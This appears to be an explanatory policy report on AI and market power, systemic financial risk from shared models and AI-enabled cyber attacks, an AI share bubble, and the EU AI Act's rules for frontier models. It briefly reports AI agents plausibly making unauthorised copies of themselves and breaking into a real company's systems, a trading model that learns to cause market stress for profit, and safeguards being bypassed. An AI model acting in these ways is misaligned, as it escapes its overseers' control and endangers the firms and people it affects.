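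Italy's authority acted against Meta before the Commission did. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* explains that the authority opened a case in July 2025 over Meta's decision to build its own assistant into WhatsApp. When Meta then shut out rival assistants, the authority widened the case and imposed interim measures.

### A dangerous model from a small firm

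Competition law generally applies when a firm has market power, when firms make an agreement, or when one firm buys another. Suppose a company with thirty employees and hardly any customers publishes a model that gives competent advice on spreading a disease. A competition authority might welcome the company as a new competitor to Google, and would have no case against it, because the company dominates no market and has made no agreement with a rival.

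Bologa points out that EU merger rules normally apply only if at least two of the companies each have a turnover above €250 million in the EU. Hugging Face has annual revenue of about $150 million, so the Commission would not normally review its sale, even though developers across Europe rely on the company. Nvidia has gone to court over the Commission's decision to review its purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli startup that also fell below the threshold. The EU's Court of Justice is due to rule in December 2026.

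Competition law would also be hard to use if a large firm published the same dangerous model. The Commission could certainly show that Google, for example, has market power, but it would still need evidence that Google had used that power to exclude rivals or exploit the people it deals with. Even then, a remedy that gives more developers access to customers or computing power could also help a careless developer, unless another authority checks the models.

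The joint statement does not discuss this problem, but its separate passage on consumer protection suggests an answer. In it, the CMA, the Justice Department and the FTC promise to watch for deceptive and unfair uses of AI. Consumer law applies whether or not a firm has market power. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, investigated DeepSeek, Mistral AI and NOVA AI over the risk that their systems would give users false information. According to Malloch and colleagues, it closed those cases in April 2026 after the companies committed to being more open about that risk.

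Khan has gone further since leaving office. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes her as saying that existing laws are enough to deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". She was speaking about the law in general, and product safety law may well reach further than competition law. In February 2024, Vestager said that competition policy had to operate alongside digital regulation, including rules on where AI should never be used. The AI Office is now responsible for checking advanced models in the EU.

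Consumer law would help only partly with the thirty-person company. An authority could act if the company lied about its safety tests. But if the company described its model honestly, satisfied customers would have little to complain about, and most of the people a disease might kill would not be its customers.

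## The view that shared models could make financial firms fail together

Financial supervisors also worry about a few companies controlling AI, even if those companies charge fair prices and never abuse their position. If hundreds of banks and funds rely on one company's model, they can all make the same mistake at the same time. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from 2021 to January 2025, became the best-known official to argue this. He had worked out much of the argument before he took office.

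### From a 2020 paper to a "nearly unavoidable" crisis

In *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), Gensler, then a professor at MIT, and his research assistant Lily Bailey considered what would happen if most of finance adopted deep learning, the technique behind today's large AI models. They thought firms could become more alike and more closely connected, and that rules from an earlier era of data analysis would probably be inadequate.

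Vereckey's *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance* summarises five ways the paper says this could make the financial system fragile. The first is that a single dataset often becomes the standard in its field, as Google's maps did for traffic, and models that learn from the same data tend to make the same predictions. The second is the design of the models, which the paper compares to the industry's reliance before 2008 on three rating agencies to judge complicated bundles of debt. The paper also warns that models at different firms could learn to coordinate, and that standard chatbots could steer many customers into the same investments. Finally, lightly regulated startups might adopt deep learning faster than banks, which would move business to where supervisors see least.

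In July 2023 Gensler made the argument to a wider audience in a speech, *“Isaac Newton to AI” Remarks before the National Press Club* (2023). By then companies were building products on foundation models, which he also called base models. He thought one or a few of these models might come to dominate, for much the same reasons the competition authorities gave. Financial firms would then get the same signal from one base model, or from one data aggregator (a company that gathers data from many sources and sells it), and make similar decisions. This is herding, and Gensler said it could encourage "monocultures", a term from farming, where one disease can destroy a field planted with a single variety. According to the Jim Hamilton Blog (2023), he thought finance already had a monoculture in the FICO score, the credit score that many American lenders use.

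Later that year Gensler told the Financial Times that an AI-caused financial crisis was "nearly unavoidable" unless regulators intervened. Vice reported that he thought it could come as soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s, and that he imagined investigators tracing it to "either one data aggregator or one model". On other occasions he spoke of the crisis of 2027 or 2034, according to OODA Loop's *Is deep learning the future of financial stability or volatility and crisis* (2023), and of 2028 or 2032. He was probably using these dates to illustrate a danger, since he described how the crisis could happen but didn't estimate its likelihood. Financial crises are common enough that one by the mid-2030s would surprise few people, so the bold part of his claim is that a shared model or data supplier would cause it.

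### Rules for single institutions

In the Financial Times interview, according to Vice, Gensler said the problem was hard to address because "most of our regulation is about individual institutions". A supervisor examines one bank, broker or money market fund at a time. He called a model that all of them use a "horizontal issue", because it cuts across the firms and the agencies that supervise them. He returned to the point in December 2023, in the SEC's *Remarks before the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023). He told the council, where US regulators discuss threats to the whole financial system, that its members' agencies generally regulate particular entities or activities and would have to think about how far these depend on the same model or data. The companies that supply the models and the cloud services are often outside strict financial regulation.

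Rules for single firms can even contribute to the problem. According to Fortune (2023), Gensler pointed out that investment advisers owe their clients a duty of care whether or not they use an algorithm. An adviser could fulfil that duty by choosing the most accurate model on the market, but if every adviser did so, they would all use the same model.

Regulators also have guidance on how firms should test their models and control the risk of errors. Gensler thought it needed updating, but said that even an updated version would "not be sufficient", because it mainly addresses risks to each firm separately. An example shows what such guidance misses. Suppose ten banks each face a 5 percent chance of a serious model error in any year. They might each have their own model, with independent errors, or they might all use one model, so that an error in it hits every bank.

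| Outcome in a given year | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of banks with a serious error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that no bank has one | about 60% | 95% |
| Chance that five or more banks have one | about 0.006% | 5% |

If ten banks each have a 5 percent chance of getting into trouble in a given year, the expected number in trouble is 0.5 a year, whether they use independent models or share one. Five or more banks get into trouble together about once in 16,000 years with independent models, but once in 20 years on average with a shared model. The shared model also produces more years in which no bank gets into trouble, so it may look safer for a long time.

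An examiner who visits one of these banks finds a 5 percent risk in either case. She could read every document the bank has about its model and correctly conclude that the bank manages the risk well, but she couldn't tell which column of the table applies without knowing what the other nine banks use.

Suppose next that the shared model is better than the ones it replaced, with an error rate of 3 percent. Each bank is safer than before, and its examiner would see an improvement. But the chance that all ten fail together is also 3 percent, which is hundreds of times the chance that five or more would have failed together with separate models.

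The 5 percent figure is invented, and real banks fall somewhere between the two columns because they have different customers and their staff sometimes overrule a model. But the danger exists even if the models have little in common. If each bank's 5 percent includes a 1 percent chance of an error in a component that all ten share, and the rest of the risk is independent, the chance that five or more fail together is still about 1 percent, more than 150 times the figure for fully independent models.

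Failures do more harm to the wider economy when they happen at the same time. A sound business can usually borrow elsewhere if one bank stops lending because its model has gone wrong, but it may not find another lender if five or ten banks stop in the same month.

### How one fault becomes many

Gensler spoke mostly about base models and data aggregators. Later official reports also discuss cloud providers, similar training objectives and the speed of automated reactions. A bank that protects itself against one of these sources of risk may still be exposed to the others.

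Banks may share a base model without knowing it. Software vendors often fine-tune a base model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that the adapted versions probably inherit the original's defects. So ten banks could buy from ten vendors, think they have diversified, and all have a model that underestimates how often restaurants go bankrupt. Each bank would lend too much to restaurants at too low an interest rate. None would look reckless compared with its competitors, and all ten would take losses in the next recession.

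The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), which gives the view of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), describes a shared failure in which many firms misjudge the same risk and misprice credit. When the losses come, important banks cut their lending or people lose confidence in them. The FPC compares this with the collective mispricing of risk before the 2008 crisis.

In trading, a shared model can cause problems without making an error. If it correctly assesses bad news and a hundred funds sell at the same moment in response to its output, prices can fall much further than the news justified.

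A shared data supplier can have the same effect as a shared model, even on banks that built their own models. If a credit bureau sends out a faulty update that records thousands of people as having missed payments, ten different models will turn down the same people. Banks that buy the same data can fail at the same time even if they have never done business with each other. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee, note that traditional stress tests do not capture this well, because they look at what banks owe one another.

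An outage at a shared cloud provider can stop firms' AI models from working even when the models are sound. The same outage might stop the AI that one bank uses to check payments for fraud and the AI that another uses to answer customers. The FPC worries that firms could then be unable to make time-critical payments, especially if they cannot move quickly to another provider. It gives the example of July 2024, when a flawed update from the security company CrowdStrike temporarily interrupted important banking and payment services.

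Government action can also cut off access to a supplier's models. According to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, ECB President Christine Lagarde described how a US export-control directive in June 2026 led a company to suspend access to two advanced models, which Europe lost abruptly. Access to one returned after some weeks, while the other remained limited to organisations that the US administration had vetted.

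Similar training objectives could make firms act alike even if they share no supplier. Suppose a hundred funds each train a model on decades of market prices and reward it for making money within a risk limit. Many of the models may arrive at the same strategy, such as selling whenever prices begin to swing. Jonathan Hall, a member of the FPC, has warned that trading agents built with deep learning could make markets "brittle and highly correlated", in the words of Financial Institutions News' *BoE looks at AI and financial stability*. He also fears that the agents' incentives could diverge from the public good. The FPC gives the example of a model that learns it earns more during market stress and starts to act in ways that make stress more likely.

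Finance had some of this uniformity before AI. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks, and that four companies supply more than half of the market for financial risk management systems. AI may therefore make an existing problem worse.

Faster reactions mainly make the other problems harder to stop. When prices fall, funds that have invested borrowed money may have to sell, which pushes prices down further and forces more funds to sell. Automated traders could go through several rounds of selling before anyone understood the first, whereas human traders might pause to find out what was happening. The evidence for a disaster of this kind is limited so far. In the "flash crash" of 2010, US shares briefly lost over a trillion dollars and then rebounded. Cecchetti and colleagues accept that flash crashes have done little damage to the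 financial system, but fear that AI could spread very fast reactions well beyond the high-speed traders involved until now.

### Where the official accounts differ

The FSB covered most of these dangers in a 2024 report, *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. The Greek news site Dnews, in *Προειδοποιήσεις για τον τρόπο που η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη αλλάζει το χρηματοπιστωτικό σύστημα*, lists dependence on a few suppliers first in its summary, followed by similar models and data, cyber attacks, and the opacity of data and algorithms. The FSB also concluded that supervisors lack the tools and information to track firms' use of AI. It recommended regular surveys, a review of existing rules and closer international cooperation.

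The same report gives a reason AI might reduce herding, which the Bank of England repeats. If AI lets investment managers tailor portfolios more closely to each client, clients may hold more varied investments and markets may move together less. This is plausible, but it depends on how deep the customisation goes, because tailored portfolios could still share a mistake about risk if the same base model helped design them all.

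The FPC's April 2025 paper discusses lending and insurance decisions, trading, service providers and cyber attacks separately, without ranking the dangers. Its main theme, close to Gensler's, is that firms can each manage their own risks well and still harm the system by acting alike. The paper describes forces that could raise or lower concentration, and lists open-source models among those that could lower it. But it also warns that many firms might rely on the same open-source components. Open models can weaken the hold of a few companies, as competition authorities would like, without making the banks that use them less alike.

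The Bank has since concentrated on trading. Parliament's Treasury Committee accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden replied in a letter published in April 2026 that the Bank was running scenarios and simulations (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). The tests were to focus on herding.

In the ESRB committee's December 2025 report, Cecchetti and colleagues rank features of AI by their effect on five familiar sources of systemic risk, such as exposure to a common shock and the lack of any substitute for a critical service. The difficulty of monitoring AI ranks first because it makes all five worse. A complex system can make it hard to see who is exposed to what, so supervisors may learn too late that an institution has no substitute. Concentration among providers ranks second and the uniformity of models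 third, and each worsens four of the five sources. Speed ranks fifth.

In the body of the report, the four authors explain that they ranked the features by how many sources of risk each one touches and did not judge how severe the effects would be. A feature that touches two sources could be more dangerous than one that touches four, so the ranking gives little reason to worry less about speed. The executive summary, which began as a draft by Google's NotebookLM, nevertheless presents the ranking as an "order of importance". Two of the authors are at American universities, and the authors state in a policy note based on the report that the views are not necessarily those of their institutions.

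Cecchetti and colleagues are more confident than Gensler about existing tools. They think the tools authorities already use against system-wide risks are mostly adequate for AI, with adjustments such as changing how much capital banks must hold and strengthening circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. Gensler said that an update would not be sufficient, but he was talking about guidance for single firms, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Cecchetti and colleagues agree with him that AI providers are beyond the reach of financial authorities. They also observe that current AI rules, including the EU's AI Act, concentrate on protecting individuals, and so may do too little about systemic risk.

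The ECB's paper of 18 November 2026, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy*, focuses more on suppliers. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the paper argues that a small group of model and cloud providers can expose banks and asset managers to shared risks even if they use AI for different tasks. On this account, firms do not have to make similar decisions to fail together. The paper adds that a bank can be exposed through its borrowers if AI changes the businesses it has lent to. It calls for better data on the use of AI, stronger oversight of critical providers, and changes to market safeguards and supervisors' capabilities.

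Two days earlier, the ECB had said in its *Financial Stability Review* that large outside providers can also strengthen banks' defences, because they often have privileged access to the most capable models and know how to use them. CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026) reports this and the ECB's complaint that such providers tend to be based outside the EU. A bank that replaces a strong shared provider with a weaker one of its own reduces its risk of failing at the same time as other banks, but its overall risk of failure may not fall, because weaker defences may make it more likely to fail on its own.

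The economists Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) instead emphasise malicious use, AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and the fact that financial crises are rare and unlike one another. Machine learning needs many examples, so even models from different developers, running on different clouds, might all fail in the next crisis because none of them had anything similar to learn from.

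## The view that AI threatens finance through cyber attacks and a market fall

At the start of 2026, most official work on AI and financial stability was about the AI that banks and funds use themselves. By the summer, the authorities were more worried about what attackers could do to banks with the newest models. They were also giving stronger warnings about the stock market, where investors have paid very high prices for AI companies' shares and lent those companies large sums. Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, has often given both warnings in the same document. The two risks have little in common apart from AI, and a government could deal with one without reducing the other.

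### From banks' own AI to attacks on banks

Bailey writes regularly to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. In April 2026, according to the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026), he named government bonds, asset prices and private credit (loans that investment funds make directly to companies) as three areas to watch more closely. Four months later he gave prominence to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

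The Bank of England's work changed in a similar way. Early in 2026 its Financial Policy Committee was still using the four headings of its April 2025 paper, three of which concern AI that financial firms use or buy. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, has a separate chapter on frontier models, mostly about the fourth heading, cyber attacks from outside.

The American company Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, between the publication of these documents. By 22 May, Anthropic had used it to find 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse, and had reported 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers. The others may have gone unreported partly because it takes time to check whether a possible flaw is real.

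Other companies had similar experiences with frontier models. In May 2026, the security company Palo Alto Networks disclosed 26 vulnerabilities in its own products, compared with fewer than five in a usual month. It said AI had found most of the underlying problems. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that the newest ones could also carry out cyber attacks. Two years earlier, models could manage only short, self-contained hacking tasks. The newest models completed both of AISI's harder simulations, in which a model must break into a small company's network through a long series of steps. No earlier model had completed either. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to solve one difficult problem that would take a human expert about 12 hours.

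Central bankers came to associate the advance with Anthropic's model Mythos, as in the title of *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements. But the Bank of England treats GPT-5.5 as part of the same advance, so one company's caution about releasing its model would not have removed the danger.

The worry about cyber attacks predates Mythos. In a Bank survey from before the latest models appeared, 82 percent of respondents put a cyber attack among the five biggest risks to the UK financial system, and 26 percent put it first. Mythos probably changed how much time supervisors thought they had.

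### Bailey's letter to the G20

The Financial Stability Board (2026) published Bailey's letter on 31 August, as G20 ministers met in Asheville, North Carolina. In its press release, the Board called the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk "the most immediate concern". Reporters took this to mean the most immediate concern for the whole financial system, as in The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. But the phrase comes in a paragraph about frontier models, so Bailey may have meant the most immediate of the dangers from AI. The letter also discusses war, government debt and share prices at length.

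The chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) argued that AI could change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. This could undermine confidence across whole markets, especially because so many firms depend on a few outside suppliers. He asked financial firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". ABA Banking Journal's *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (2026) reports that he also told them to expect more vulnerabilities and faster updates to repair them.

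Those requests are within a financial regulator's usual remit, but Bailey also asked governments to prioritize the safe and responsible release of AI models. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes him as saying that many jurisdictions "do not have the protocols in place" to manage how companies develop, release and deploy the most advanced models.

This matters to bank supervisors because banks can repair their systems before attackers get a powerful new model only if the developer gives defenders access first. A supervisor can order a bank to fix its software but has no say over the developer's release date. Bailey was writing to finance ministers, whose governments can make laws about such releases. On the FSB's own role, the press release says only that the FSB is considering what it can do within its mandate.

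Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that by November he was also calling for countries to cooperate in testing new models before and after release, and that he especially wanted China to take part.

### How a flood of software flaws could disrupt many banks

When a bank finds a security flaw, it has to confirm that the flaw is real, judge how serious it is and work out which systems contain it. It must then write a fix or get one from the supplier, test it, and install it without interrupting payments. Old technology and large numbers of outside suppliers slow this down. An attacker may need only one overlooked flaw. For this reason, *A Mythos moment?* suggests that the costs may favour attackers, although the same AI models also help defenders.

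If AI speeds up the search for flaws but not the repairs, the number of known, unrepaired flaws grows. Banks can respond by patching faster, but patches also cause failures. If a bank installs 100 patches a month and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an outage, the chance of at least one outage that month is about 10 percent. If the number of patches rises twentyfold, as Mozilla's fixes did, the chance rises to about 86 percent. This assumes staff test each patch as carefully as before, though they would probably have less time for each one.

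These numbers are invented, and Mozilla's surge may have come partly from a one-time backlog. But the Bank of England expects financial firms to need substantially more and faster patching in every scenario it considers. It argues that this need could become a systemic risk even if AI never enables reliable attacks on well-defended targets.

An outage at one bank mostly affects that bank and its customers. The danger to the financial system comes from software and suppliers that many banks share. If someone finds a flaw in a widely used program, attackers can exploit it at several banks at once, or the supplier may shut down its service as a precaution, interrupting every bank that uses it. The supplier may also have too few engineers to help every client at the same time. A faulty update from a shared supplier can do similar damage without an attack, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024.

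Loss of confidence can then spread the damage to firms whose systems still work. During an incident, it may take hours or days to learn how many institutions the attackers have reached. A bank that cannot tell whether another bank's records are accurate has good reason to hold back payments to it, and depositors who cannot see their balances may try to move their money once they can. Each would be acting sensibly, but together they could leave a sound bank short of cash.

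The Bank's July report describes three ways the cyber threat could develop. In the best case, AI's cyber attack skills improve and spread slowly, and firms adapt in time. Banks then have to patch their systems constantly and deal with occasional outages, but the effects on financial stability remain manageable.

In the middle case, AI improves further but still cannot reliably attack well-defended targets at scale. Large banks and major suppliers protect themselves, while smaller suppliers fall behind. Problems then spread to many banks through a shared supplier, or through a telecoms or energy company they all depend on.

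In the worst case, AI improves quickly, criminals or hostile states get hold of it, and firms adapt too slowly. Attackers could then exploit similar flaws at several institutions at once and disrupt payments, trading and settlement (the final exchange of money for securities).

How quickly attackers gain access to the best models matters in all three. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models on their own computers, where they can refuse harmful requests, although people sometimes get around these safeguards. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to control because users can often remove the safeguards easily. AISI estimates that open-weight models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed models. If so, a bank has less than a year to fix the vulnerabilities a new closed model can find before a comparable model is available to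 everyone.

Defence could also make banks dependent on a few AI developers, since banks that need frontier models to find and repair flaws quickly will probably buy them from the same ones. The Bank mentions this dependence even in its best case, and it is another form of the reliance on shared models that worried Gensler.

### Reasons to doubt the cyber warnings

The July report contains much of the evidence a sceptic would use. AISI's simulated networks were small, and nobody was watching for intruders or trying to remove them, whereas a large bank employs people to do both. METR, an independent research organisation, concluded in May that AI agents inside the leading companies could plausibly make unauthorised copies of themselves, but not robustly. The Bank takes this as a sign that the models still struggle to work covertly and reliably in realistic conditions.

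Sceptics can also point out that selected organisations could use the strongest models to repair their software before most attackers had anything comparable, and that heavy use of these models is expensive. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre still recommends familiar precautions as the best near-term defence, such as installing patches quickly and controlling access. On this view, Mythos made an old problem more urgent, and banks that had already dealt with it properly have less to fear.

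This is a good argument against assuming that a model could bring down a well-run bank tomorrow. It is weaker as a forecast, because the Bank's caveats date from June, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face. It also does little to answer the point about patching, which depends on AI finding flaws faster than banks can safely repair them. There is already strong evidence that AI can find flaws quickly. It is much less certain whether banks can keep up, and outsiders will find that hard to judge until something goes wrong.

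### A fall in AI shares

The second danger is a market fall, which could happen even if no AI model ever helped an attacker. Investors have bet that AI companies will earn enormous profits, and lenders have financed the data centres that those profits are supposed to pay for. If the profits look likely to disappoint, investors may sell. Even safe and useful AI could cause heavy losses if people had paid too much for it. Poor progress in AI would reduce the cyber danger but would probably make a market fall more likely.

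The BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* reports that in December 2025, before Mythos, the Bank described share prices as "particularly stretched" for companies focused on AI and raised the possibility of a "sharp correction". Prices then rose further. By late June 2026, an index of semiconductor companies had gained 97 percent since January. AI companies made up about half of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, compared with about a quarter in 2022. Since that index accounts for about half of the value of the world's shares, the AI companies in it made up roughly a quarter of the world total.

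Many AI companies have reported strong earnings, and the Bank accepts that forecasts of long-term growth support their valuations, so high prices alone don't prove there is a bubble. But the forecasts depend on companies getting enough chips and electricity, continuing to raise money, and selling to businesses that may adopt AI slowly. AI could also succeed without making today's leading companies as profitable as investors expect. The ECB points to competition from cheaper models, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil*.

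The Bank thinks that a fall in share prices alone would be unlikely to threaten UK financial stability directly. Leverage, or investing with borrowed money, is one of the things that could make such a fall systemic. Hedge funds' borrowing to invest in shares had grown by around 40 percent in a year, and the funds had concentrated more of their positions in sectors such as semiconductors. When prices fall, these funds may have to sell other assets, including government bonds, to repay their lenders.

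Some funds sold to ordinary investors also amplify price movements by design. For example, a fund that promises twice the daily return on AI shares might take $100 from investors, borrow another $100 and buy $200 of shares. If the shares fall 10 percent, to $180, the investors have $80 left after subtracting the debt. The fund must now hold twice that amount, or $160 of shares, so it sells $20 worth into a falling market. American funds of this general type held about $200 billion, far less than the $15 trillion in similar funds that do not borrow, but the funds that borrow tend to sell at the same time.

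Debt is the other concern. For years the "hyperscalers", the large technology companies that build most of the data centres, paid for them mainly out of their own income, but in 2025 that income was no longer enough. Five of them (Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle) accounted for 3 percent of outstanding high-grade corporate bonds in US dollars at the end of that year, but more than 15 percent of those issued in the first months of 2026. Riskier AI companies are borrowing too. AI companies accounted for 41 percent of new US high-yield bonds, which are issued by companies with weaker credit, excluding bonds that only replaced older debt.

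The companies also depend on each other financially. A technology company may invest in an AI developer that then spends the money on the technology company's chips or cloud services, an arrangement called circular financing. The sale counts as revenue, but it is hard to know whether the developer would have bought as much if its funding had come from elsewhere. If the developer gets into financial trouble, the technology company loses both the value of its stake and a customer.

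Much of the debt also runs for more than ten years, while the equipment may become outdated much sooner. Most of the money so far has paid for buildings rather than the chips inside them, but even a building can lose its value if it cannot supply enough power or cooling for newer chips. The lender may then have poor security for a loan that has years to run. Customers still want older chips while new ones are scarce, which is some evidence that the equipment stays useful for longer.

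### The Bank of England's scenario

To estimate the damage to Britain, the Bank's staff considered a hypothetical fall that begins in the United States when investors lower their expectations of AI's productivity and profits. They assumed that:

- US shares fall by 45 percent over six quarters.
- The extra interest that companies pay to borrow, compared with safe borrowers, rises by 3.5 percentage points. A company refinancing £10 million of debt would pay £350,000 more a year.
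- The dollar falls and stays low.

UK GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points as a result. Higher borrowing costs account for about half of the fall, and lower share prices for about 36 percent. This helps explain why the Bank pays so much attention to debt. British companies that have nothing to do with AI would suffer because lenders would be more cautious about all borrowers.

A loss of 2.2 points would seriously damage the economy, but the Bank does not expect it to cause a banking crisis. Its stress tests in 2024 and 2025 covered economic shocks at least as bad, and British banks withstood them. The scenario estimates what would follow from a 45 percent fall but does not forecast one.

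The reassuring part of the scenario depends on the markets for US and British government debt continuing to work well. The Bank says the consequences could have been more significant if they had not. That assumption may be too optimistic. Hedge funds that lose money on AI shares might sell government bonds to raise cash. Investors also expect AI to speed up economic growth and so make public debt easier to bear, so bad news about AI could also make them doubt governments' finances. Both would happen when the rest of the financial system most needed a safe asset.

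A cyber attack could also happen during a market fall. The Bank warns that geopolitical tension makes attacks more likely and that attacks could amplify other stresses. If a payment system was down, a fund that could normally sell assets and repay its lender in an afternoon might be unable to do so, and the lender would not know whether the missed payment was a technical fault or a default.

### The warnings of November 2026

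The ECB and the Bank of England both returned to the subject in November. In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), Vice-President Boris Vujčić wrote that AI companies' valuations depended on "very ambitious earnings expectations", and that circular financing made real demand hard to gauge. He did not think euro area banks had material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets, but they could still lose money through their links with investment funds and other non-banks, where the ECB considers the safeguards less developed. He described cyber threats and dependence on a few suppliers as operational risks, separate from the danger of a market fall.

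The Bank of England's next report, published on 26 November, estimated that the hyperscalers' AI-related bonds would more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings (Dow Jones, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). Their debts and other commitments had passed $4 trillion. Many of these commitments, including leases and guarantees to other firms that build data centres, do not appear as debt in the companies' accounts. The Bank worried that these commitments could come under strain if expectations of AI revenue fell (Bloomberg, *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*, 2026).

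Major share indices had already fallen by around 4 to 6 percent over three months because of doubts about AI and technology companies, according to an earlier version of Milliken and Seers's Reuters story. World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* reports that companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of value in a single week, although prices later partly recovered. The Bank thought that some hedge funds had made the fall worse by cutting their borrowing, but it found only limited effects on other markets.

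People who think the warnings are overstated can reasonably cite this episode, along with the hyperscalers' mostly high credit ratings and the banks' good results in stress tests. But a fall of 5 percent puts much less pressure on borrowers than one of 45 percent. The Bank expects more severe losses to force investors to sell in other markets, including government bonds, and the autumn fall was too small to show how such selling would affect those markets.

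The Bank's decisions suggest it worries more about funds and markets than about the solvency of British banks. Alongside its December 2025 warning, it announced the first cut in banks' capital requirements since the 2008 crisis. In November 2026 it proposed a further cut for British lenders, which Bloomberg reports could free around £100 billion for lending.

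## The view that the most capable models are the source of danger

Andrew Bailey asked governments to manage how companies release frontier models because a bank supervisor cannot do it. In the EU, the AI Act gives much of this job to the Commission. The Act's rules for the most advanced models start from what a model can do, regardless of who uses it.

Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a system that the EU AI Act calls high-risk because of its use, such as a credit-scoring tool, to a supersonic aircraft. It compares a highly capable general-purpose model to a powerful jet engine, which could go into a civilian or a military plane. By this analogy, the model may be dangerous before anyone has decided how to use it.

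The case for starting with the model is largely practical. A developer can test a model once before release. Otherwise, each of the thousands of firms that later build on it would have to discover the same danger. If the developer lets anyone download the model, nobody can recall the copies. Rules about the model can also cover developers that competition law cannot reach, such as the thirty-person company with the dangerous disease model.

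### The definition, clause by clause

The EU AI Act defines "risk" as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, so a very unlikely disaster can count if it is severe enough. Article 3(65), as published on the European Commission's website, sets several conditions a risk must meet to be systemic.

The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. On this reading, a new model that writes convincing scam emails creates no systemic risk by doing so, however much fraud results, because older chatbots can write them too. A model that can break into well-defended banks when weaker models cannot could create systemic risk.

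Because the Act measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models, a risk could stop meeting this condition without becoming less severe. Suppose only the best models can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Three years later an ordinary model might do it equally well, and on a literal reading the risk would no longer be specific to the most advanced models, although the pathogen would be just as deadly. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the classification may change as society adapts to more capable AI. That is a reasonable answer for software flaws, which companies can repair, but it is less convincing for diseases, since vaccines and hospital beds take much longer to provide.

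The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", through either the model's reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to any of five interests, which range from public health to society as a whole. A model with a few hundred users could therefore qualify if it could foreseeably help one of them cause an epidemic, even if no epidemic has occurred.

Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model to the products other firms build on it. The clearest example is a hidden security flaw in a model used by thousands of products. Help with making weapons is a less clear example, because a terrorist could get all the help he needs from the developer's own chatbot. But every product built on the model might give the same help, which is probably enough to meet the requirement.

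### How the Act classifies a model

The European Commission's *Article 51* places a model in the systemic-risk category if suitable tests and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can make this decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria for the decision, which include the model's size, test performance and number of users.

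Because tests take time, the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic, such as multiplications). The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* uses a threshold a hundredth as large, 10^23 operations, for treating a model that can generate language as general-purpose.

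Meta's Llama 3.1 shows how the arithmetic works. Engineers usually estimate training compute by multiplying three numbers: the model's parameters (the adjustable values it learns), the tokens of text it learns from (a token is a word or part of one), and six. The six is there because each parameter takes about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to improve it. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

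6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta published the same figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That figure is nearly four times the threshold, which a model of this size would cross after training on about 4.1 trillion tokens.

A developer whose model is above the threshold has to notify the Commission, but it can argue that the model does not belong in the category. That argument has to rest on what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A promise to use the model carefully would presumably not be enough.

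### What the provider must do

Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the extra duties of a provider whose model is in the category:

- **Evaluate the model**, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm.
- **Assess and reduce systemic risks** at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use.
- **Record and report serious incidents** to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures.
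- **Protect the model and the computers it runs on** against cyber attack.

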